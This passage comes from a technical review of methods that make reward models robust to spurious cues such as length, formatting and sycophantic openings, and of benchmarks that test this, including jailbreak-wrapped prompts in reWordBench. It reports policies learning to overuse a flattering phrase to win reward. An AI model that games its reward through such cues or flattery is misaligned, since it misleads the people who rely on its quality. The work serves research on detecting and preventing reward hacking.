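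The comparison somewhat favoured the rubric-based model, because the researchers fitted it partly on unaltered rankings from three other tasks but fine-tuned the ordinary reward models only on the altered job pairs. The rubric would probably also protect less well against a length bias than against stereotyped job recommendations. Few criteria are likely to correlate with such recommendations, but several, such as thoroughness, are likely to correlate with length, so their weights can absorb a preference for longer answers.

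### Results on unfamiliar criteria

A rubric-conditioned model is more useful if it can apply criteria it has not seen. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, trained RewardAnything on 150 of them, and kept the other 50 for a test called RABench. To make the training data, they asked ten language models to respond to each prompt following a principle. Four strong models then graded the responses, and an algorithm combined the grades into a consensus ranking.

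RewardAnything also learns through GRPO. How closely its scores and ranking match the consensus determines 85% of its reward, and the format of its output determines the rest. Mistakes lower the reward more when the difference in quality is large. If the consensus scores for three responses are 5, 2 and 1, putting the second above the first is a worse error than swapping the last two.

RewardAnything ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly on RABench's unseen principles, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, and 82.5% for the much larger GPT-4.1. A version trained and tested without principles scored 67.4%. A version trained on the same data by imitation, without reinforcement learning, scored 62.3%, lower than the original Qwen3-8B.

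These figures partly reflect how well a model judges general quality, which is enough to rank many of the pairs without following the principle. FsfairX, an ordinary reward model, scored 71.4%. GPT-4.1 was also one of the four judges that set the correct answers, and the same four judges supplied RewardAnything's training labels. Two human annotators checked every ranking, and the test includes only those both accepted. Even so, rankings that reflect a bias shared by the four judges could be marked correct in both training and testing.

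R3 uses more varied data. Anugraha and colleagues sampled 20,000 examples from public data sets and generated rubrics where none existed. They then had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explain and score each example, and discarded about 6,000 in which its verdict differed from the recorded label. This removes errors by DeepSeek-R1, but it also removes cases in which DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer by following the rubric and a spurious cue had misled the original rater. R3 learned to imitate the remaining explanations and verdicts.

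Every rubric in R3's tests is new to the model, so the results don't measure how much accuracy it loses on unfamiliar rubrics. An older model, Prometheus, gives some indication. On FeedbackBench, its grades matched the correct ones more closely than R3's did (0.79 against at most 0.72 for R3, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it scored 55.0% on RM-Bench, where the best R3 model reached 84.0%. Anugraha and colleagues suggest that Prometheus may be adapted to the kind of rubric in FeedbackBench.

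RM-Bench measures how much style affects a reward model's ability to pick the correct answer. In its hard setting, the correct answer is plain and concise, while the incorrect one is longer and more heavily formatted. In the easy setting, the styles are reversed. A model that ignored style would do equally well on both. The table combines figures from the two papers, and the three rubric-reading models are all Qwen3-8B, with or without further training.

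| Model and source of the result | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, an ordinary reward model (Yu and colleagues) | 89.3% | 52.6% | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (Anugraha and colleagues) | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| R3 (Anugraha and colleagues) | 89.0% | 71.9% | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (Yu and colleagues) | 76.4% | 74.4% | 2.0 |
| RewardAnything (Yu and colleagues) | 89.4% | 84.4% | 5.0 |

R3's training improved accuracy in both settings but left the gap unchanged. Yu and colleagues gave their model a principle that put factual accuracy above presentation style and length, and the gap was small even before training. Their setup may differ from R3's in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the rubric's wording reduced the model's reliance on style, while training mainly improved its ability to find the correct answer.

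That principle named the cues that the benchmark varies. A developer cannot name a cue they do not know about, which is also a problem when removing biases one at a time. A general instruction to put accuracy first might also protect against unnamed cues, but this result does not separate its effect from the effect of naming style and length.

Having a rubric also helped R3. In a smaller training experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, RM-Bench accuracy was 83.5% with the rubric and 76.3% without it. Removing the written reasoning from the training data reduced accuracy more, to 71.2%.

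### How length can still affect the score

A rubric that does not mention length gives it no direct weight. But the score adds up the judge's verdicts, and the judge reads the whole response before giving them. If it tends to rate longer answers as more accurate, clearer and more complete, length raises the score through all three criteria.

Adding more criteria reduces random error but not a bias that all the criteria share. Suppose each verdict has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a longer answer gains 0.05 on every criterion. If the criteria have equal weight, the random error in the average has a standard deviation of about $0.3/\sqrt{10} = 0.095$ with 10 criteria and 0.047 with 40. The gain from length is 0.05 in both cases, because length raises every verdict by the same amount.

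Using probabilities can make the score more sensitive to such a bias, because a slight preference for length always changes the probability margins but affects true-or-false scoring only when it changes a verdict. If extra length raises the probability of "true" by 2 percentage points on each criterion and lowers the probability of "false" by as much, every margin rises by 0.04, and so does the score. That is enough to decide an otherwise tied pair. Jiang and colleagues do not test whether padding a response changes the verdicts.

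The rubric generator can also introduce the bias. In the earlier data set, the accurate answer always wins and is also longer in 80 of 100 pairs. Suppose one rubric asks for "thorough detail", which the judge assesses by length. The judge then picks the preferred answer in 80 pairs and fails in 20, for an average reward of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Another rubric asks for accuracy, but the judge recognises the more accurate answer in only 70 pairs, so the average reward is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Training would favour the rubric about detail, even though accuracy determines every preference in the data.

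Rubric-ARROW's generator receives only the prompt, so it cannot copy a feature of one particular answer into the rubric, as Crome's oracle did with the introductory sentence. The generator can still learn that some types of criteria tend to predict preferences. The bonus for brevity does not prevent this, since a criterion like "thorough detail" is already short.

On the chat portion of RM-Bench, averaged over the difficulty settings, Rubric-ARROW scored 67.8%, while RewardAnything scored 76.7% when instructed to put accuracy above style. Both started from Qwen3-8B. The rubrics may account for only part of the difference, because the scores come from different papers and RewardAnything also writes out its reasoning. Still, the comparison shows that criteria trained to recover preferences do not necessarily reduce style bias more than a single well-chosen instruction does.

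### Training without interventions

Unlike Crome, none of the four systems described in detail here trains on causal interventions. Rubric-ARROW's reinforcement stage uses recorded preferences. R3 uses existing labels and explanations that agree with them. RewardAnything generates new responses for each principle, but they come from different models and can differ in many ways at once.

Gaebler and colleagues come closest. They change the user's prompt to measure sycophancy, and they rewrite some harmful responses to make them less specific. They also request feedback that justifies each possible rating, so the pool contains both sycophantic and independent responses. However, their preference labels come from a model's ranking of the finished responses, whereas Crome bases the label on the instruction given to the oracle.

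This is closer to the experiments that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend, because the ranking can show that a change made no difference. But an AI model produces the ranking, and most of the responses differ in more than one attribute.

A developer could combine the two approaches by training a rubric-conditioned judge on pairs like Crome's. When a pair contains a response and a padded version of it, the judge should give both the same verdict on accuracy and rate the padded one lower on conciseness, if that is in the rubric. When the second version instead has one factual error inserted, only the verdict on accuracy should change. Training on these pairs would directly penalise a judge whose verdicts on unrelated criteria change with length, which preference labels for whole responses cannot do.

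## Causal methods that remove spurious cues without a rubric

Writing criteria requires labour or an oracle model, and the criteria can reintroduce spurious cues. Some researchers have instead changed how a reward model learns from ordinary preference pairs, or edited the model after training. Only some of these methods require the developer to name the cues in advance.

### Penalties on a named cue

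Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, dealt only with length. Their reward model produces two scores from one internal representation, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the sum of the two and adds the term

$$\left|\rho(r^Q, L)\right| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

where $L$ is the response's length in tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. Minimising this term makes $r^L$ follow length and removes the correlation between $r^Q$ and length. The developer then discards $r^L$ and uses only $r^Q$.

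On test data, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the score still favoured longer responses. It was right on 82.4% of pairs where people preferred the longer response and 45.4% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. An ordinary reward model was right on 86.8% and 39.3%. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the pairs, so ODIN must have picked the longer response about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

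A score can have no correlation with length and still favor longer answers, because the correlation is computed across many prompts, while each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, with scores of 0 and 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words, with scores of −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation across the four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, so training can remove the correlation without changing any preference.

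Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, extended the idea to any cue that a developer can measure. They sort responses into bins by the amount of the cue and penalise differences between the bins' score distributions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. Wang and colleagues point out that independence between score and cue is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to ignore the cue.

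The penalty can also penalize a perfect reward model. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the correct answer in 80% of pairs and the incorrect one in the other 20%. A model that gave every correct answer 1 and every incorrect answer 0 would average 0.8 on answers with the phrase and 0.2 on answers without it. The penalty would push these averages together, even though the phrase has no effect on the model's scores. A conditional version avoids this by applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses.

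The conditional version did much better in that experiment. After training with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.67% of test prompts. This fell to 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. The user's suggested answer was always correct in these prompts, so the test measured use of the phrase more than agreement with users' mistakes.

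The ranking reversed when Wang and colleagues trained policies to classify film reviews. On reviews mentioning a concept that the training data had linked to positive sentiment, average accuracy was 73.9% with an ordinary reward model, 88.0% with the unconditional penalty and 57.6% with the conditional one. The developer therefore has to choose the right form of independence as well as name the cue.

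### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, requires no list of cues. An ordinary reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, $h$, and computes the score from it with one linear layer. CausalRM first divides $h$ into 128 numbers meant to carry the causal attributes ($z^c$) and 512 meant to carry everything else ($z^{nc}$), then computes the score from $z^c$ alone.

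Four further terms in the loss control what goes into each part:

- A penalty on the information in $z^c$ discourages the model from keeping details that do little to predict preferences.
- A reconstruction term requires the two parts together to retain most of what was in $h$.
- An adversarial term trains a second scorer to predict preferences from $z^{nc}$ and trains the rest of the model to make those predictions fail.
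- A penalty on $z^{nc}$ stops its values from growing without limit.

These terms separate information by whether it predicts preferences, not by whether it is causal or spurious. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the adversarial scorer could predict 80% of the preferences if $z^{nc}$ contained length, so training would remove length from $z^{nc}$. The reconstruction term discourages the model from discarding length altogether, so length would tend to end up in $z^c$, which determines the score. The penalty on $z^c$ might still remove length, but only if length added little to the information the model already had about accuracy.

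One of the paper's tests used this kind of predictive cue. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of training dialogues. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both preferred and rejected responses. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same kind of model trained on unaltered data.

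| Reward model | Same source as the training data | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | −11.4 | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | −8.9 | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | −4.0 | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | −1.7 | −1.1 |

The ordinary model lost more accuracy than following the prefix can explain. If the researchers added the prefix independently to each response, only one response had it in 42% of test pairs. Blindly following the prefix in those pairs would reduce accuracy on them from 70.6% to 50%, and overall accuracy by 8.7 points. The rest of the loss suggests that the model had also learned less about content, because the prefix made so many training pairs easy.

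CausalRM did better than its loss would suggest. InfoRM, the method it extends, already had some of this protection. InfoRM limits the information behind the score but has no separate non-causal part. The prefix is a polite opening, like the one in Crome's global-warming example. The CausalRM paper calls it a sycophantic cue, although it does not agree with any claim by the user.

For the length test, the researchers grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and averaged the scores in each group. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other models' averages varied much more and fell noticeably for longer solutions. This is the reverse of the usual bias toward longer solutions, so subtracting points for length would have made it worse.

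This is weaker evidence than the prefix test. The groups contain solutions to different problems, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so we can't tell from the averages whether padding a given solution would change its score. As with ODIN, constants that differ between prompts could hide a preference for length. The standard deviation also depends on the scale of the scores, so a model that gave nearly every solution the same score would do well on this measure.

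On unaltered data, CausalRM was somewhat more accurate than an ordinary reward model. It averaged 70.1% on mathematics, compared with 67.9% for the ordinary model, and 72.3% on dialogue, compared with 70.6%. It scored 1.8 points lower on MATH, the harder of the two mathematics sets it had trained on, but 2.6 points higher in each field on data sets from other sources.

### Recovering the prompt from the answer

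*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a response that does what the prompt asks should reveal what the prompt was. For example, if an answer says that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics act only on bacteria, the question is easy to guess, and adding compliments to the user does not make it easier.

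Their method, CARP, measures this with a prompt decoder. The language model Llama-3-8B and an attached sparse autoencoder, a network that describes text with a small number of active features, convert the response into a list $u$ in which only the 192 strongest features are nonzero. The decoder then uses a linear formula to predict $e$, Llama's internal representation of the prompt. The semantic alignment score is the squared error of that prediction,

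$$s(x,y) = \left\| \hat{L}u + \hat{b} - e \right\|_2^2$$

so a lower score means a closer match. The decoder learns from 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them written by other large language models. The four writers have different habits, so the features their responses share are more likely to reflect the prompt.

Two theorems support the claim that style hardly affects the decoder's prediction. They assume that a response's representation is the sum of a part set by the prompt's intention and a part set by style, and that style is independent of the prompt. The second assumption fails when a prompt asks for a table. The bound for a new response also includes a term that grows with stylistic variation and does not shrink with more training data.

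The test results are more encouraging. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 300 preferred responses to be either longer or more sycophantic, and the decoder gave the original the better score in 87.7% of cases. With only one response per prompt, the figure was 79.3%, and quadrupling the number of prompts raised it only to 83.3%. Having several writers answer the same prompt therefore helped.

The score is no substitute for preference labels, however. Asked to separate the preferred response from the rejected one, it was right 48.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Lu and colleagues therefore use it to adjust the Bradley-Terry loss. If $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and $s_c$ and $s_r$ are their alignment scores, the loss for a pair is

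$$-\ln \sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in Crome's loss. The strength of the resulting update is proportional to one minus its value. For two responses with equal rewards, it is normally 0.5. If the preferred response matches the prompt better and the added term is −2, the strength rises to 0.88. If it matches worse and the term is +2, the strength drops to 0.12. Training thus relies more on pairs in which the preferred response is also the more relevant one.

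With the published settings, the adjustment is much larger than in this example. For the larger model, $k$ is 64,000, and the term switches off when $s_c - s_r$ exceeds 0.005, which happens for about 7% of pairs. Just below that threshold, the added term is 320 points. Unless most differences are hundreds of times smaller than the threshold, pairs in which the label and the alignment score disagree would have almost no influence while the term is active, and the method would work much like a data filter. Lu and colleagues activate the term only after the first of two passes through the data, so every pair counts normally once.

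The threshold exists for safety. A refusal says little about the harmful request it answers, so it looks off-topic, and the alignment score favours a response that complies. This is similar to the fault in RRM's borrowed answers, and the results on RewardBench show it in both methods:

| Reward model (Gemma-2-9B) | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
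| RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 84.4% |
| CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 83.22% for the ordinary model to 86.83% for CARP, weights each category by its number of pairs. RRM reached 85.93% on the same measure, which is most of that improvement. With a smaller base model, Gemma-2-2B, RRM scored higher than CARP (75.51% against 74.54%), and CARP's safety accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

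The rewrite tests examine spurious cues more directly. Lu and colleagues lengthened a preferred response without changing its content, then shortened the lengthened version. They compared these two rewrites, so both texts had passed through the rewriting model, much as in Reber and colleagues' method. The ordinary model picked the shorter text, apparently the choice counted as correct, in 24.6% of cases. CARP picked it in 48.0%, close to the 50% expected from a model with no length preference.

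A third rewrite was long and polite but drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary model preferred the on-topic version exactly half the time. CARP preferred it in only 64.2% of cases, even though the test was designed around the quality CARP is meant to detect. Both results come from helpfulness prompts only. Lu and colleagues also warn that the score can favour an answer that is on topic but factually wrong, so accuracy still depends on the preference labels.

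### Editing a trained reward model

All the methods above require training a reward model. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) instead alter an existing reward model's calculations while it scores a response. They target five cues: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.

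They first run the model on 500 examples from RewardBench and record the activity of every neuron (a single number computed inside the network) at the end of each response. For each cue, they rank neurons by the correlation between their activity and the amount of the cue, and select the $k$ neurons with the most positive correlations and the $k$ with the most negative. An automated search chooses $k$ for each cue, using accuracy on the same 500 examples.

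When the model scores new responses, each selected neuron gets its median value from those examples. If $m^*$ stands for these fixed values, the model compares two responses $x_1$ and $x_2$ by

$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

The selected neurons now have the same activations for both responses, so a difference in length can affect the result only through other neurons. A neuron that tracks length may also carry information about completeness, which the edit would remove.

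In one example, a wrong but heavily formatted explanation of why leaves change colour beat a short, correct one by 0.016 points before the edit, but the wrong explanation lost by 0.063 afterwards. The changes across whole benchmarks were also small. The table compares the edit with two simple corrections for length. One subtracts 0.001 points per character, and the other estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts that trend.

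| Reward model and correction | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.0% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM, neurons edited | 89.1% | 86.2% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX (7 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, neurons edited | 86.8% | 89.0% | 49.0% |
| FsfairX, fixed length penalty | 89.7% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, length trend removed | 90.1% | 59.6% | 80.1% |

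Shinoda and colleagues' method avoids the losses that the length corrections cause on the easy setting, where the better answer is also the more elaborate one, but it leaves FsfairX's bias in place. The gap between the easy and hard settings was 38.6 points before the edit and 39.9 after it. The search selected only 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, compared with 21,500 of 1.2 million in GRM, where the gap shrank a little. Removing the length trend overcorrected, so FsfairX then did much better when the correct answer was the plain one.

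The edit reduces accuracy only slightly. Its largest loss on RewardBench was 1.1 points, for GRM on pairs in which the better response had fewer paragraphs. FsfairX lost 0.7 points on the same type of pair, so the edit made both models worse at handling one of the cues it was meant to suppress. The results for bold text are inconclusive, because every model scored either 66.67% or 100% on the pairs in which the better response had less bold text, which suggests there were only three such pairs.

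BiasReducer's small edit had a larger effect, raising agreement with voters by 18 points. The weak results here may therefore come more from how Shinoda and colleagues choose and change neurons than from a limit on repairing finished models.

### Comparison with rubric-based pairs

The table compares these methods with Crome's rewritten pairs on what each one demands of a developer.

| Method | Must the developer name the cues? | Is an oracle model needed? | Can it repair an existing model without retraining? |
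|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | No, but the oracle names criteria | Yes, for criteria, rewrites and checks | No |
| ODIN | Yes, length only | No | No |
| Independence penalty | Yes, and measure them in every response | No | No |
| CausalRM | No | No | No |
| CARP | No | No, but other language models supply extra answers | No |
| Inference-time intervention | Yes, five style cues | No | Yes |

The accuracy figures are not enough to rank the methods. Crome and CARP can be compared indirectly on RewardBench, because both were tested against RRM. Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome scored 5.4 points higher than RRM, and Lu and colleagues report that CARP scored 1.0 point higher on the four-category average. The difference favours Crome, but the two groups used different preference data, and Lu and colleagues had to change how RRM handles ties to fit a Bradley-Terry model.

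The other methods lack even that link. ODIN's figures come from Vicuna-7B, an older model, and CausalRM's come from Qwen2.5 models trained on different dialogues and on mathematics. The inference-time results use a filtered version of RewardBench without the 500 examples used for tuning. The experiments on CausalRM and the independence penalty both attached a phrase to 80% of the preferred responses, but one measured how accurately the reward model ranked responses and the other counted how often a trained policy used the phrase.

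## Testing the reward model on spurious cues and unfamiliar data

High accuracy on a benchmark does not show what a reward model relies on. To find out, a tester has to edit responses in known ways and see how the scores change.

### A test procedure

Suppose the prompt asks why antibiotics don't cure a cold, and a 60-word answer explains it correctly. A tester can proceed in four steps:

1. Edit the answer but leave its content on every criterion alone, for example by padding it to 200 words, adding bold headings or opening with a compliment. The score should stay about the same.
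2. Change the content on one criterion, for example by claiming that antibiotics kill viruses. The score should fall.
3. If the model reads a rubric, keep the answers and change the rubric. Rewording a criterion should not affect the ranking, but asking for the opposite should reverse it.
4. Repeat the tests on prompts and responses from sources that the model did not train on.

A model that gave every response the same score would show no change after padding, so the padding test is informative only alongside the error test. The error test also provides a scale for judging the effect of padding. A shift of 0.3 points after padding is small if a factual error lowers the score by 3 points, but large if an error lowers it by 0.4.

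*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a similar combination of comparisons to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for quality. A language-model judge compares a response with an expanded version that is no better, and a complete response with a truncated one. A judge that follows length alone will choose the longer text both times. Three of the five judges preferred the expanded text, but they also chose the complete response over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they had a length bias but also responded to quality to some extent. Claude slightly preferred the original to the expanded text and chose the complete response 96% of the time.

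The tester also has to decide which cues to vary. Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer on an existing benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, with separate sets of pairs for length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. No such list is complete, and new data can expose a missing cue because its correlation with quality may be different there.

### RewardBench and reWordBench

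RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a winning and a losing response. The prompts cover ordinary chat, difficult chat (where the differences between responses are subtle), safety (where the model should often refuse) and reasoning (code and arithmetic). The usual score is the average accuracy over these four categories, and random guessing would score 50%.

By early 2025 the best reward models scored 95% or more. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, asked how much of this was overfitting. They applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench's pairs, in three families:

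- Controlled edits follow a template. One wraps the prompt and response in quotation marks, another adds "and true is true" five times, and a third encodes the prompt by shifting every letter.
- Naturalistic edits imitate the noise of real use, such as typing errors, paraphrases, and text translated into Spanish and back.
- Domain-targeted edits apply to code, mathematics or safety. One puts a jailbreak, a text designed to make a chatbot abandon its rules, around a harmful request.

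Some of these edits aren't neutral, since a reader might reasonably mark an answer down for stray quotation marks. Wu and colleagues therefore apply most edits to both responses in a pair and check only whether the model still ranks them correctly.

All ten of the leading reward models tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%. Seven of the models score responses separately, and the one with the highest original accuracy among them lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. RewardBench can therefore be a misleading guide to which model is best as well as to how good it is.

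The mathematics pairs in RewardBench contain a spurious cue. The correct solution always gives the final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always gives it under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could rank every pair correctly without checking any mathematics. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%.

Most of the other edits reveal little about length bias because they change both responses in the same way. For example, a reward model might add half a point per hundred words to its rating of accuracy. Two 100-word answers with accuracy ratings of 7 and 6 would then score 7.5 and 6.5. If a tester pads both with 300 more words, they score 9 and 8, and the ranking stays the same. If the tester pads only the worse answer, it wins by 8 to 7.5. A model can therefore be stable on most of reWordBench and still prefer longer answers.

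Wu and colleagues also trained a more robust reward model without any rubric. They paraphrased each response $y$ as $\tilde{y}$ and minimised

$$\left(R(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha \left(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the response's rating in the training data and $\alpha$, which they set to 10, determines how strongly the model must give both versions the same score. The table shows accuracy before and after the edits.

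| Category | Ordinary model, before | Ordinary model, after | Regularised model, before | Regularised model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases alone roughly halved the drop in accuracy in both chat categories, although most of the edits are nothing like paraphrases. The size of the drop can be misleading, however. In the safety category, the drop shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8 only because the regularised model started lower, and that model was still less accurate than the ordinary one after the edits.

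To test Crome, Srivastava and colleagues wrote to Wu and colleagues, who had not released reWordBench, and then rebuilt the benchmark from its description. They used OpenAI's models for paraphrasing, translation and transcription, where the original used other systems. They report 23 edits instead of 28, apparently in part because they group the typing errors together. Scores on the rebuilt version can therefore be compared with each other but not with those in the original paper.

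### Crome's accuracy on RewardBench

The main results come from reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model from Google. All were trained on UltraFeedback, so the third column measures accuracy on new pairs from the same source as their training data.

| Model | Version | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | pairwise | 74.55% | 81.22% | 59.97% |
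| RRM | pairwise | 75.20% | 82.54% | 64.68% |
| Crome | pairwise | 74.02% | 87.84% | 72.71% |
| Ordinary | Bradley-Terry | 74.60% | 79.14% | 61.48% |
| RRM | Bradley-Terry | 74.75% | 83.46% | 65.69% |
| Crome | Bradley-Terry | 74.00% | 85.46% | 69.81% |

Crome outscores RRM on RewardBench by 5.3 points in the pairwise version and 2.0 in the Bradley-Terry version. Chance variation between training runs doesn't explain either lead, because the standard deviation of the average score across three runs was about 0.1 points for both pairwise models and 0.3 for both Bradley-Terry models.

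Much of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety. In the pairwise version, Crome led by 12.4 points on safety and 7.1 on reasoning, which together account for 4.9 points of its 5.3-point overall lead. In the Bradley-Terry version, Crome led by 10.9 points on safety but trailed by 3.3 on difficult chat (65.8% against 69.2%), and it was about a point behind RRM on average across the three categories other than safety. The pairwise version built on Qwen2.5-7B, which led by only 1.1 points overall, was also about a point behind on average across those three categories.

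RRM is also a weak baseline for safety, because its labelling rule can rank harmful instructions above a refusal taken from another prompt. Its pairwise version scored 74.7% on safety, below the ordinary model's 77.5%. Crome beat the ordinary model by 9.7 points, so most of its safety gain over RRM doesn't depend on that flaw.

### Crome on edited responses

In Crome's chart of individual edits on reWordBench, the pairwise version of Crome beats RRM on 21 of the 23 edits, with an average lead of 9.1 points across all 23. This is an unweighted mean, and three jailbreak edits, with leads of 50.7, 50.1 and 28.0 points, contribute 5.6 of the 9.1 points. The average lead on the other 20 edits is 4.1 points.

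Crome's median lead over all 23 edits is 5.6 points, close to its 5.3-point lead on the unedited pairs. For a typical edit, then, Crome's advantage may come mostly from being more accurate before any edit and only slightly from losing less accuracy when the pairs are edited.

Srivastava and colleagues also report that RRM loses 21.54% of its RewardBench accuracy after the edits and Crome loses 19.78%, a modest difference. Applying these percentages to the RewardBench scores would put Crome 5.7 points ahead after the edits, compared with 5.3 before. But the scores in the table above imply losses of 21.6% for RRM and 17.2% for Crome, a clearer improvement. They say their calculation follows Wu and colleagues in averaging over kinds of edit, but Wu and colleagues average over individual pairs. Publishing each model's accuracy on the same pairs before and after each edit would settle how much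 robustness Crome adds.

The jailbreak results are useful for safety, but they measure resistance to manipulative prompts more than resistance to spurious cues in the response. They also depend on the base model. When Srivastava and colleagues built pairwise models on Qwen2.5-7B, Crome did worse than RRM on three of the four jailbreak edits, by 4.5 to 9.0 points, and its average lead on reWordBench fell to 3.0 points.

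Swapping the formats of mathematics answers tests a cue more directly, and the results are more consistent. Crome led RRM by 24.5 points with Gemma-2-9B, 15.2 with Qwen2.5-7B and 13.7 with Gemma-2-2B. The lead with Gemma-2-9B is more than three times Crome's lead on unedited reasoning pairs. This is good evidence that Crome relies less on the box than RRM does, even though the oracle model was given no information about that cue.

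Crome's worst result was on appended code, where it scored 31.1 points below RRM. This edit adds the wrong program after the right one in one response, and the right program after the wrong one in the other. Python never runs the second program, because the first has already returned its result. Both responses contain the same two programs in opposite orders, so a model that judges all the code regardless of position has no basis for preferring either response. Such a model fails to understand the program, but it is not obviously relying on a spurious cue. With Qwen2.5-7B, Crome led RRM by 19.8 points on this edit, so Crome's training data alone does not explain the failure.

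### When the correct answer is shorter

Srivastava and colleagues tested length bias separately by selecting RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is shorter than the incorrect one. Each row shows results for pairs with at least the given difference in length, and all three models are pairwise.

| Minimum difference | Pairs | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1,105 | 65.25% | 68.60% | 83.08% |
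| 50 tokens | 970 | 64.38% | 67.99% | 83.20% |
| 100 tokens | 761 | 63.54% | 67.74% | 83.24% |

A 14.5-point lead on 1,105 pairs is far too large to be due to chance. Crome's accuracy also holds steady as the difference in length grows, while the other two models become slightly less accurate.

The table doesn't show how the models do when the correct response is longer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right minus accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is right. A model that preferred short answers would do well in the table but have a large negative bias on this measure.

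The published figures allow a rough estimate of each model's accuracy on the pairs outside the 20-token subset. It is about 91% for all three models, if each model's accuracy over all 2,985 pairs is close to its average over the four categories. The difference in accuracy between pairs inside and outside the subset is then about 25 points for the ordinary model, 22 for RRM and 8 for Crome. On this estimate, Crome has not replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones.

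The type of prompt may still explain part of the improvement. A refusal is usually shorter than a set of harmful instructions, so the subset probably contains many safety pairs, and safety is Crome's strongest category. Srivastava and colleagues don't break the subset down by category. To isolate the effect of length, they could pad the incorrect response in pairs that both models rank correctly and count how often each model changes its choice.

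### Accuracy on new data and with better training data

On new UltraFeedback pairs, Crome was slightly less accurate (74.02%) than RRM (75.20%) and the ordinary model (74.55%). Crome may have stopped using cues that help only in UltraFeedback, like the length rule in the example of 100 pairs, but noise in the rewritten pairs could also explain the loss. The loss is much smaller than Crome's gains on RewardBench and reWordBench, though these aren't separate sources of unfamiliar data, because reWordBench reuses RewardBench's prompts and responses.

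RewardBench 2, a newer and harder benchmark, is another source of test data. In most of its categories, the model must pick the best of four responses, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.74% | 33.75% | 63.93% | 54.89% | 58.59% | 77.94% | 57.97% |
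| RRM | 55.79% | 37.50% | 66.12% | 57.33% | 75.15% | 79.90% | 61.97% |
| Crome | 65.26% | 31.87% | 61.75% | 66.67% | 73.94% | 81.86% | 63.56% |

Crome's overall lead over RRM drops to 1.6 points. It does much better on factuality and safety, but scores below even the ordinary model on mathematics and on following precise instructions. The low mathematics score is surprising given Crome's large gain on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. The answer's format reveals the preferred response in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, so that benchmark is the less reliable measure of mathematical judgement.

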